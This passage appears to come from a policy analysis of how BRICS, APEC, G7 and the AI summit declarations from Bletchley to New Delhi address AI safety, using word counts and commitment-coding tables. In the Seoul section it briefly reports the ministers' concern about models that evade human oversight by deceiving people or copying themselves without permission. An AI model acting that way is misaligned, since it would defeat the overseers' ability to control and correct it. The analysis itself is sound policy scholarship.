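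They then say that this governance must operate under national regulatory frameworks and the United Nations Charter, respect sovereignty, and be representative, accessible and oriented towards development. Safety comes later in the sentence that lists these conditions, after data protection and the rights and interests of humanity. The host's summary, on the BRICS Brasil website, similarly gives most space to each country's freedom to write its own rules, build research capacity and foster "technological autonomy", and ends with protecting citizens from AI's potential risks.

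The statement falls below the third step because its declared purpose is to make AI governance serve development and include more countries. It lists preventing serious harm as one of several qualities that such governance should have. A generous reader could still place it on the third step, since the whole document is about AI governance.

### What "safety" means beside sovereignty and access

The BRICS statement leaves sovereign governments to decide what is safe. If governance operates under national frameworks, each government can set its own threshold, and no member has to accept another's judgement that a model is dangerous. The leaders mention risk but do not propose a shared test for it. This arrangement might work for a system that one country buys and uses at home. It works less well for a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack, because the victims may live in a country whose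 regulators had no say over the system.

Access also changes the meaning of safety. For a government whose citizens cannot use advanced AI, exclusion is itself a harm, and safety is one of the qualities the technology should have when it arrives. There is a good argument for treating access and safety together, because building capacity can improve safety. A country without trained engineers or computing power cannot test the systems it imports, so it has to trust foreign companies to have done so.

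But access and safety can also conflict, because giving more people access to a model includes more who might misuse it. The leaders did not say which aim should come first, so each member can endorse the combined wording and still prioritize the one it prefers.

### New Delhi commits to Rio

In September 2026, when India was host, BRICS leaders committed "to implement" the earlier statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), which quotes the AI paragraph of the New Delhi declaration at length. The Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’, push for coordinated global rules* calls this the central AI commitment and reports that all 11 members adopted the declaration. Its headline overstates what the leaders promised, because implementing a statement that puts AI under national frameworks would leave each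 member with its own rules.

The leaders went slightly further than their ministers by committing to implement the Rio statement. In The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, BRICS ministers only reaffirm their support for implementing it. "Commit" is one of the stronger verbs, but the promise is only as precise as the statement, which a member could claim to have implemented by training programmers or passing a data protection law.

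The quoted paragraph shows that BRICS leaders now want cooperation to make AI resources more accessible "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". They also want energy efficiency, AI for science, economic growth and the mitigation of "potential risks", all to secure a fair and prosperous future for every country. Access is the main aim, and safety qualifies it. The passage does not describe the risks, assign anyone to study them, or mention Xi's study group.

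Elsewhere in the declaration, according to Mint, the leaders listed malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes among the challenges of the digital world. Deepfakes are a clear case of AI misuse, but the passage covers digital security as a whole. The leaders also wanted closer cooperation towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", which concerns dependence on foreign technology much more than dangerous AI.

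Finance is the area in which BRICS comes closest to giving a group work on AI risk. In The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), the leaders acknowledge the efforts of two existing groups, one on financial technology and the other on information security, to assess the opportunities and risks of new technologies. They also stress the importance of annual cyber exercises. These activities could well cover AI-assisted attacks on banks, but the leaders were recording work that already existed, and its subject is the resilience of financial systems.

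The New Delhi declaration also mentions AI in connection with factories, electricity grids and intellectual property. The safety grade is the same as in 2025, although a count of mentions would make 2026 look like a high point for AI in BRICS texts.

### APEC: a programme for growth

APEC leaders adopted their first five-year programme on AI, the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, at Gyeongju, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025. In its opening sentence, they recognise AI's potential to bring innovation, productivity, competitiveness, prosperity and resilience (APEC, 2025). In the second paragraph of the accompanying declaration, they say that AI's rapid advance and demographic change are reshaping the region (APEC, 2025).

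The initiative's aims include building AI skills across economies and workforces and creating good conditions for investment in AI infrastructure, according to the National Center for APEC's *APEC Korea 2025 Conclusion and APEC China 2026* (2025). Those aims concern the spread of AI, so the initiative is at most marginally relevant to AI safety. Xi made a more ambitious governance proposal in his closing remarks, calling for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, as GDN Online reported. The leaders' joint text, however, was an economic programme.

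China then became host. In the days before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, its officials proposed a leaders' statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being that would also address unsafe development of the technology, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, said on 17 November that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI after discussing its "safe deployment and responsible application" (CNA, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*).

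Two days later the leaders of APEC (2026) adopted the Shenzhen Outlook. Despite its unusual title, it is an agreed text. It opens with "We, the Economic Leaders of APEC", and APEC's website files it as the 2026 leaders' declaration. In the section on innovation, the leaders name AI only once, in the title of the Gyeongju initiative. They "commend APEC's efforts to advance discussions" on digital and emerging technologies, citing the initiative as an example. They also support "responsible approaches", which keeps half of Chen's phrase but omits "safe deployment".

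ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) noted how little this was, given that observers had expected China to promote AI regulation. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) described a four-year roadmap that included AI governance. The wording supports the first reading, because it praises past discussions rather than setting out a roadmap, and the four-year plan in the Outlook is about digital trade.

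### Where the Outlook mentions risk

The Outlook's clearest reference to harm is in its twelfth paragraph, where the leaders encourage member economies (APEC's term, since Hong Kong and Taiwan take part) to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". AI is surely one of those technologies, so the phrase counts as a passing mention. But data breaches and most scams are ordinary digital crime that would exist without advanced AI. The leaders make only a general request to all member governments and give no APEC body a task.

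The same sentence reads differently in Russian and Chinese coverage. Vesti.ru's *Лидеры АТЭС призвали бороться с мошенничеством и злоупотреблениями ИИ* (2026) quotes the twelfth paragraph as warning of deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other new technologies". The summary in UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) also mentions malicious use of AI. Both resemble the ministers' text from earlier in the year, which acknowledges "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026).

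The drafters may have started from the ministers' sentence and taken "AI" out of the English version late in the negotiations. Taiwan's delegation told reporters that members were still arguing over terms such as "AI" and "SI" (presumably superintelligence), which gives this idea some support. A loose translation could also explain the difference. The grade would be the same in any of the three languages, but a reader of the Russian or Chinese version would think the leaders had warned about AI by name.

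Loss of human control does not appear in the Outlook's innovation section. Xi raised it in Shenzhen, where he urged China and the United States to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and with one of the two largest economies against them, the host may have been unable to get stronger wording than "commend."

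### The APEC mechanism that does exist

APEC can assign work to a body and require a report when its members agree on the subject. In a separate statement on employment and prosperity, APEC's leaders (2026) made the group's human resources working group responsible for follow-up. Senior officials will include progress in an annual report. A similar arrangement for AI safety, with a named body and a duty to report, would meet the fourth step.

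The adopted text is about jobs. The leaders promise training, support for small firms and help for workers who have to change occupation. The word "safety" occurs once, in a line about using technology to improve occupational safety and health, and "risk" does not occur. The text keeps the concern for human welfare from the statement that China had proposed, but it replaces "AI" in the title with "digital and emerging technologies" and omits the part about unsafe development.

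APEC participants below the leaders' level wrote more freely. At a forum in Chengdu in July 2026, ministers, officials and business leaders discussed how to make AI "secure, responsible and inclusive", according to APEC (2026). CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* reports that the digital ministers also supported open-source AI with suitable security safeguards. Like the G7 leaders at Evian, the APEC leaders adopted only a small part of what their ministers had prepared on AI risks.

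### What crossed from one host to the next

Leaders have carried the Osaka principles forward more than any other text in the three groups, reaffirming them under the Indian presidency in 2023 and the Brazilian presidency in 2024. The principles are also the only surviving text in these groups that explains how a safe system should behave. On a strict reading they pass the test of sustained treatment, but the later communiqués mention them only in passing and don't require anyone to act on them.

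The BRICS statement passed from Brazil to India, and the APEC initiative from South Korea to China. One handover is little evidence that either will last, and both new hosts had their own reasons to keep AI on the agenda. India had held an AI summit in February, and China wanted a larger role in AI governance. BRICS mainly kept its claim to access and national control, with safety as a condition, while APEC kept a programme for skills, investment and adoption.

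The contrast with the G7 suggests that more detailed wording is less likely to last. The Hiroshima process covered the dangers of advanced AI in much more detail than anything in these groups, but the G7 leaders' texts no longer mentioned it by the third change of host. The wider groups kept wording that almost every government could accept, because it either required nothing of them or offered them something. Access to AI is easier to agree on than safety because many members stand to gain from it, whereas safety work may restrict what a member's own companies can build or sell.

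APEC's initiative runs until 2030, so Vietnam, the host in 2027, and later hosts can cite it until then without negotiating a new text on AI. Senior officials will have to report every year on technology and employment, but the leaders have not asked for an annual report on the misuse of AI.

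## The declarations of the AI summits, Bletchley to New Delhi

The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 used the word "risk" 18 times in their declaration. In February 2026, about three times as many countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the word. Both summits were about AI alone, so the drafters did not drop the word to make room for trade or war, as they might have at the G7 or the G20.

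Heads of government attended all four summits in this series, but only the Seoul Declaration is strictly a leaders' text. It begins "We, world leaders", while the other three were issued in the name of countries or participants. The table shows the grade for each summit's main text on the same four-step scale.

| Summit | In whose name | Signatories and date of count | Grade | Next summit in the series |
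|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Countries | 28 countries and the EU, at the summit | Section of its own | 2024, no host given |
| Seoul, May 2024 | World leaders | 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024 | Section of its own | France |
| Paris, February 2025 | Participants | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 13 February 2025 | Passing mention | Not mentioned |
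| New Delhi, February 2026 | Participants | 91 countries and international organisations, 24 February 2026 | Passing mention at most | Not mentioned |

### Bletchley: misuse, control and catastrophe

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the United States and China among its 28 countries. The countries agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

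The Bletchley Declaration begins with familiar concerns such as fairness, bias and privacy, then treats frontier AI separately. It defines frontier AI to include narrower systems with dangerous capabilities as well as general-purpose models. It attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do things their makers did not want. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern, and says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No G20, BRICS or APEC text graded so far uses wording nearly as strong.

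The countries use fairly strong verbs. They "resolve" to act four times, including to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. They also assign developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and evaluation. But the network has no name, members or deadline, and each country may choose its own policies according to "national circumstances", so the declaration stays on the third step. The closest it came to a mechanism was the summit series itself, since the countries planned to work through "future international AI Safety Summits" and to meet again in 2024.

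On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met with executives from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to discuss safety testing. China was not in this smaller group. The meeting produced a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which is weaker evidence of agreement than the declaration.

### Seoul: three government texts and a company pledge

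The Seoul summit produced four documents in two days, some of which ministers or companies agreed to, rather than the leaders. The leaders met online on 21 May 2024, with President Yoon of South Korea and Prime Minister Sunak of the United Kingdom as hosts, according to The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. The participants were the same group that had discussed safety testing at Bletchley, namely the EU and ten countries (the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea).

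The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) makes safety one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. The leaders support the creation of AI safety institutes, recognise the "particular responsibility" of companies that develop and deploy frontier AI, and continue to back the G7's Hiroshima code. They refer only to a "broad range of risks" and mention no specific harms, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

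The leaders also welcomed an annex on the science of AI safety, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints. The annex is more practical and lists possible steps, including sharing information about what models can do, monitoring safety incidents, and writing evaluations together. The leaders "intend" to define priorities and report progress, and they have a "shared ambition" to form an international network. The annex falls short of the fourth step because it sets no deadline and names no one to receive the reports.

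Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day. China, Brazil and Ireland had all attended Bletchley but were not among the signatories. The ministers went further than the leaders, according to the Australian government's copy of the statement. They recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

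The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes severe unless someone reduces it. They did so "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. This date was an aim rather than a commitment, and the ministers did not give the job to any particular body. As at Evian and Shenzhen in 2026, the more detailed language on danger was in a text below the leaders' level.

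The company pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came on the first day. Sixteen companies agreed to it, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes the main promises:

- to assess the risks of their models at every stage, from development to use
- to set thresholds for unacceptable risk
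- to explain how they will keep their models below those thresholds
- to keep investing in their ability to evaluate safety

The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot reduce its risks sufficiently. No government promised anything as definite at Seoul, but the pledge is voluntary and the companies set the risk thresholds themselves. The British and South Korean governments announced it, as AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows, but the eleven leaders did no more than "note" it. The UK government highlighted that the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed. China's government signed neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text, so the pledge was the only Seoul document with a Chinese signatory.

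### Paris: safety in the past tense

France and India co-chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the participants' six priorities: access, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international coordination. The word "safe" appears twice, each time in a list of adjectives. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

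One paragraph of the statement opens with the need for "Trust and Safety". The participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in safety cooperation and note the voluntary commitments made there. They then promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. Disinformation is a form of misuse, but they assign the work to nobody, so the grade is a passing mention. A generous reader could award the third step because safety has a paragraph. The statement doesn't mention frontier AI or thresholds, though ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by then.

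The participants created or welcomed several bodies in Paris. Nine countries founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, computing and technical help. Plans also included an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on jobs. The participants reaffirmed plans, agreed at the United Nations, for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Paris text contains no instruction for the panel to study dangerous capabilities, though the panel might well do so.

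EU member states had endorsed the statement by written procedure on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). For them, at least, the summit served to announce a finished text.

It is unclear exactly who signed the statement because the published lists differ. The Élysée's list of 11 February has 73 entries, with Estonia listed twice. Without the duplicate, it contains 57 countries and 15 other bodies, including UNESCO, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an advocacy group) and the AI company Hugging Face. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website adds Cambodia, for 58 countries, but omits all the other bodies except the EU and the African Union Commission, which makes the statement look like an agreement between governments.

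The number of signatories then rose. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency had expected that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave a total of 61 countries on 13 February, and Kirton later counted 62. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, with the United Kingdom citing its "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*.

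### New Delhi: "secure and trusted"

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the text with its list of signatories. The declaration covers seven themes, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI: access to computing, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. The seventh has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI".

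Under that heading, the participants recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", and of technical solutions and suitable policies. They call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis for trust and for AI's benefits. They think it important to understand "the potential security aspects" better, but do not say what those aspects are. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects tools, benchmarks and good practice. Someone could use such a platform to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but the participants do not call for such tests.

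The section has its own heading, so on format alone it would reach the third step, but it names no harm. "Robust" could cover malfunction and "secure" could cover tampering, which would count as a passing mention of harm at most. On the strict reading used for Biarritz, the grade would be "absent".

The participants use "voluntary" ten times, applying it to almost every platform and set of principles in the text. They "take note of" most of these, the weakest wording in the earlier table of verbs. India, as host, cannot have found the word "safety" unacceptable, since it appeared in the BRICS declaration that India oversaw seven months later. However, the February participants were different and included the United States. Negotiators already had a revised text on 10 February, the date of the draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

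Published totals of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration differ because countries joined in stages and some counts leave out international organisations. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. A day later, Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) gave 86 countries. The two figures agree if the other two signatories were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

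The embassy's list has 89 names. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from the days after Bangladesh joined and before the other two did. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, which matches the total of 91 once the UN agency is added. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar, still gave 91 in the second half of March.

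The declaration does not mention another summit, but two more are planned. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would host the 2027 meeting, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Paris participants had also not mentioned the next summit, which India was due to hold, although they looked forward to four other AI events.

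### Counting the words

The table below gives a hand count of selected words in the main declarations, with the rate per thousand words in brackets. The count leaves out titles, lists of signatories, footnotes and the Seoul annex, but includes the section headings in the New Delhi text. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". "Secure" does not include "security", and "inclusive" does not include "inclusivity".

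| Word | Bletchley | Seoul (leaders) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words, approximate | 1,135 | 682 | 795 | 916 |
| safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| secure | 0 | 2 (2.9) | 2 (2.5) | 2 (2.2) |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| inclusive | 6 (5.3) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| growth | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 2 (2.2) |
| frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |

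Seoul had the highest rate of "safe" and "safety" in the series, but that is misleading because four of the leaders' 12 uses are in the names of documents or meetings, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and five more are in the repeated trio of safety, innovation and inclusivity. The Bletchley countries used the words less often relative to the length of their text but explained what they feared. The rate for "risk", which falls at every summit, is a better guide because drafters rarely put that word in a slogan.

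The rate of "growth" hardly changes, so it did not replace "safety". "Inclusive" disappears in New Delhi, although that summit had the most countries and the most text on sharing AI widely. The participants expressed the same idea with "access" and "democratizing". A count of single words can miss a subject that drafters have renamed, so safety may also appear in the New Delhi text under other names. "Security" occurs there twice, and the participants call for "robust" AI once, so the text covers safety slightly more than the zeros suggest.

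The texts are so short that one extra use of a word adds between 0.9 and 1.5 to its rate, so a difference like that between 1.3 and 2.2 for "growth" is not meaningful. The choice of document matters more. The Seoul annex contains another 15 uses of "safe" or "safety", and counting all the Seoul texts together would give a much stronger impression of what the leaders had agreed.

### A lost purpose or a wider membership

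On one reading of these texts, the series lost its purpose. The Bletchley countries set out to identify the safety risks of frontier AI and build policies to deal with them, but the participants in New Delhi did neither two years and three months later. Dawn reported that critics called the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the same change more favorably, as a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world.

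The other interpretation is that the series gained countries that were absent at the start. Of the 87 states on the embassy's list, 61 had not been at Bletchley, including Russia and Iran. The number of African states rose from three to 12. The Bletchley countries had resolved to "broaden" their cooperation on frontier risks, so a larger membership was part of the original plan. Governments that will buy and use AI systems have a fair claim to join the discussion, and many of them need computing power and trained people before they can test those systems.

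Supporters of this view also point to the endorsements by the United States and China in 2026. These are important because most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries, but both had already endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. China then signed neither government text at Seoul, and the United States rejected the Paris statement, so New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley whose declaration both countries endorsed.

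More countries have joined, but this has not yet produced anything on AI safety, since the new members endorsed a text that places no obligations on them in that area. Wider membership alone cannot explain the loss of safety language, because the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia all accepted the passage on catastrophic harm in 2023. Agreement was easier that year because the United Kingdom had chosen safety as the summit's theme and only 28 countries had to agree, rather than 89. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of the host's theme from the effects of size and changes of government.

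The hosts also overlapped. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, in Seoul, while India co-chaired the third and hosted the fourth. Safety was prominent only at the first two, when the United Kingdom was a host, so its reappearance at Seoul barely meets the test of sustained treatment.

### Safety returns outside the series

Some of the same governments returned to frontier AI in a separate text on 9 November 2026, after an online meeting that President Macron had called. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories write that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global" and that no state, company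 or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the supporters want better incident reporting and independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

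France, Canada and the Netherlands had endorsed the New Delhi declaration nine months earlier. Either they had wanted stronger language in February and failed to get it, or later events changed their minds. In both cases, they found it easier to write about frontier risks in a new, smaller group than at the AI summits, which had begun with that subject.

Two weeks later the United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a "race to the bottom" on safety standards. He proposed that countries use comparable assessments and common terms, and share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), but his proposals are not binding.

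The word may also return to the original series. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Switzerland's two priorities for the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI.

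## What counting the commitments shows

By the G7 Research Group's count, AI took up a larger share of the 2025 Kananaskis summit than of any other G7 summit, with 47 commitments in one statement. A year later, Evian produced no general AI commitments by the same count. The four-step scale, however, ranks Evian one step above Kananaskis. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers define a commitment and assign it to a subject.

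### How a text becomes a number

The rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). The program, at the University of Toronto, runs the research groups that follow the G7, the G20 and BRICS. A passage has to pass five tests to count as a commitment:

- it is discrete, with an action or a goal of its own
- it is precise enough for someone to check
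- it binds the members politically
- it concerns the future
- it applies to the members themselves, or to bodies they control

The verb usually determines whether a sentence passes the third test. "Commit", "will" and "intend to" pass, "support" and "encourage" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "note" do not. "Call on" also fails, unless the members control whoever they are calling on. In October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code and called on AI developers to follow it, and neither statement would count.

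The leaders' orders to ministers in the same statement might have counted as commitments, but the leaders issued the statement between summits. Kirton lists only the six AI commitments from the May communiqué. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, acknowledges a similar gap in the word count. She says the count would have been higher if the leaders had launched the Hiroshima process at the summit, but they ordered the process in May and the code came in October.

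Coders then split the sentences into commitments. "And" generally separates two commitments unless they are very similar, while "or" does not. At Charlevoix, the leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals in developing AI, which coders counted as three commitments. The leaders also promised to encourage industry to invest in AI while addressing "accountability, assurance, liability, security, safety, gender and other biases and potential misuse", which coders counted as one. The sentence covering safety, security and misuse therefore counts a third as much as the sentence on participation.

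Repetition raises the count further. The Apulia leaders promised an action plan on AI at work and a brand for the Hiroshima code, and each promise appears twice in Kirton's list of 25. At Kananaskis, a blueprint for small firms accounts for four commitments, and exchanges of skilled workers account for at least four more. Even the remark that "scaling these efforts remains essential" counts as a commitment, though it does not seem to bind anyone to a particular action.

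A longer text will therefore usually score higher. The Kananaskis statement on AI has one commitment for every 38 words, and the whole Apulia communiqué has about one for every 43. Because these rates are similar, the number of AI commitments depends heavily on how much space the host gives the subject.

The manual lets coders assign several subjects to one commitment, but in recent totals each commitment seems to be counted only under the subject of its document. In Kirton's table for Evian, each subject's total equals the total for one document, so the frontier AI passage in the growth statement counts as macroeconomic. Under the manual's rules, that passage could contain two to four AI commitments. At Kananaskis, the same practice raised the AI total, because a promise to encourage girls to study science counted as one of the 47 AI commitments.

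### The series from 2018 to 2026

The table's AI counts up to 2025 and its summit totals for 2018 and for 2023 to 2025 come from Kirton's 2025 paper. The other totals and the 2026 figures come from Kirton's later assessment of Evian. The shares are calculated from these numbers.

| Summit | AI commitments | All commitments | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 315 | 7.6% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 71 | 1.4% |
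| Online, 2020 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 429 | 0.2% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | 545 | 0% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 653 | 0.9% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | 465 | 5.4% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | 148 | 32% |
| Evian, 2026 | 0, or 10 with the text on minors | 172 | 0%, or 5.8% |

Between the Apulia and Kananaskis summits, the number of AI commitments nearly doubled, but their share of all commitments rose almost sixfold, mostly because the total fell. *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) puts the fall at 68% and describes the remaining pledges as "fewer but more focused". If the Kananaskis leaders had made as many commitments overall as the Apulia leaders, their 47 AI commitments would have been 10% of the total.

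Figures in the trade and development chapters of *G7 France: The Évian Summit* show the same effect. Trade had 51 commitments in both 2023 and 2024, but its share rose from 8% to 11%. Development fell from 44 commitments in 2024 to 13 in 2025, but its share stayed at 9%.

Some accounts count 70 AI commitments at Kananaskis. These consist of 47 from the AI statement, 21 from a separate statement on quantum technology, and one on each subject from the chair's summary, so 22 of the 70 are about quantum technology. The 70 make up 47% of the summit's commitments, a percentage that is easy to confuse with the 47 commitments in the AI statement. Kirton's total of 127 AI commitments since 2018 also includes the 22 on quantum technology, and would be 105 without them.

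Kirton gives AI's share at Kananaskis as 36%, because he divides the 47 AI commitments by the 130 commitments in the summit's separate statements and leaves out the 18 in the chair's summary. Including those 18 lowers the share to 32%. Either percentage is defensible, but the lower one is easier to compare with other years, when the total covers all of a summit's documents.

Kirton counts five commitments on AI among the 195 the G20 made at Johannesburg in 2025, or 2.6%. He calls most of them unambitious and says they focused on Africa. The 2.6% share is almost three times Hiroshima's, but one of the six Hiroshima commitments was the order that led to the G7's code for advanced AI, so a summit can start work that matters for safety even when very little of its text is about AI.

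### The same promises under different definitions

These figures count a promise to help small firms use AI the same as a promise to test dangerous models, so none of them measures attention to AI safety. Kirton prints the AI commitments for each summit, so readers can recount them under other definitions. The table leaves out Biarritz and Cornwall, which had one AI commitment each, neither about safety.

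The last column is a hand count of commitments on misuse, malfunction, human control, security or AI risk in general. It also includes any that refer to the Seoul summit or the Hiroshima process. Another reader might reach slightly different numbers.

| Summit | AI commitments listed | Coded as "risks" by the group | Contain "safe" or "safety" | Contain "risk" or "risks" | Safety by subject, read generously |
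|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 23 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Not given | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Not given | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The result depends on what is counted. Kananaskis has the most AI commitments. The share of G7 AI commitments under the group's "risks" code fell from 88% at Charlevoix (21 of 24, one of which is not printed in the list) to 17% at Kananaskis. The words "safe" and "safety" appear too rarely to show a trend. When commitments are classified by subject, Apulia has the most on safety, and Hiroshima and Apulia have the highest shares, at about a third each.

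The fall from 88% to 17% is probably exaggerated. The "risks" category for 2018 included at least one promise on skills and retraining, but for Kananaskis the coders left out similar promises on girls' science education and AI skills in business.

The eight Kananaskis commitments that the group coded as risks cover privacy and human rights, intellectual property, changes at work, the environmental effects of energy use, and general aims such as "responsible" or "trusted" AI. None of them is about safety in the narrow sense. The group gave no risk label to the leaders' promise to raise awareness of reporting under the Hiroshima code, although that promise refers to the G7's main guidance on dangerous systems.

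Counting the words "safe" and "safety" is misleading in a different way. One of the two Apulia commitments with the word "safe" is about workers' skills, and the other is about sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. The single use at Kananaskis is in the title of the previous year's action plan on work. The Apulia promise that the members' AI institutes would work together on risk management contains neither word, though it is one of the most relevant commitments in the series.

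Counting by subject avoids these mistakes but depends on judgement. The Hiroshima count includes the stocktaking of generative AI and the order to ministers, though neither mentions danger. A stricter reading would exclude all seven Kananaskis commitments, since five qualify only because they cite the Hiroshima process and the other two because they refer to "negative externalities".

Two results hold under every definition in the table. The leaders made almost no AI commitments from 2019 to 2022, so there was hardly anything to classify. Safety accounted for no more than 17% of the AI commitments in the Kananaskis text. The other changes from summit to summit depend too much on the definition to support a claim that attention to safety rose or fell.

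### Counting by machine

Automated text analysis could apply one rule to every summit and so avoid the apparent change of standard between 2018 and 2025. Kirton and Jessica Rapson's article *AI for Global Governance* (2022) is, according to its subtitle, about using predictive machine learning to make G7 and G20 summits more efficient. Kirton cites it in support of using AI to help members keep their promises, which is a different task from measuring what leaders write about AI safety.

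The published lists show how a simple keyword search could go wrong. A search of the Charlevoix commitments for the letters "safe" also finds "safeguarding privacy". A search for "risk" finds four commitments, all about people "at risk" of being left behind or left out. The same search finds nothing in the Kananaskis commitments, though the group coded eight of them as risks.

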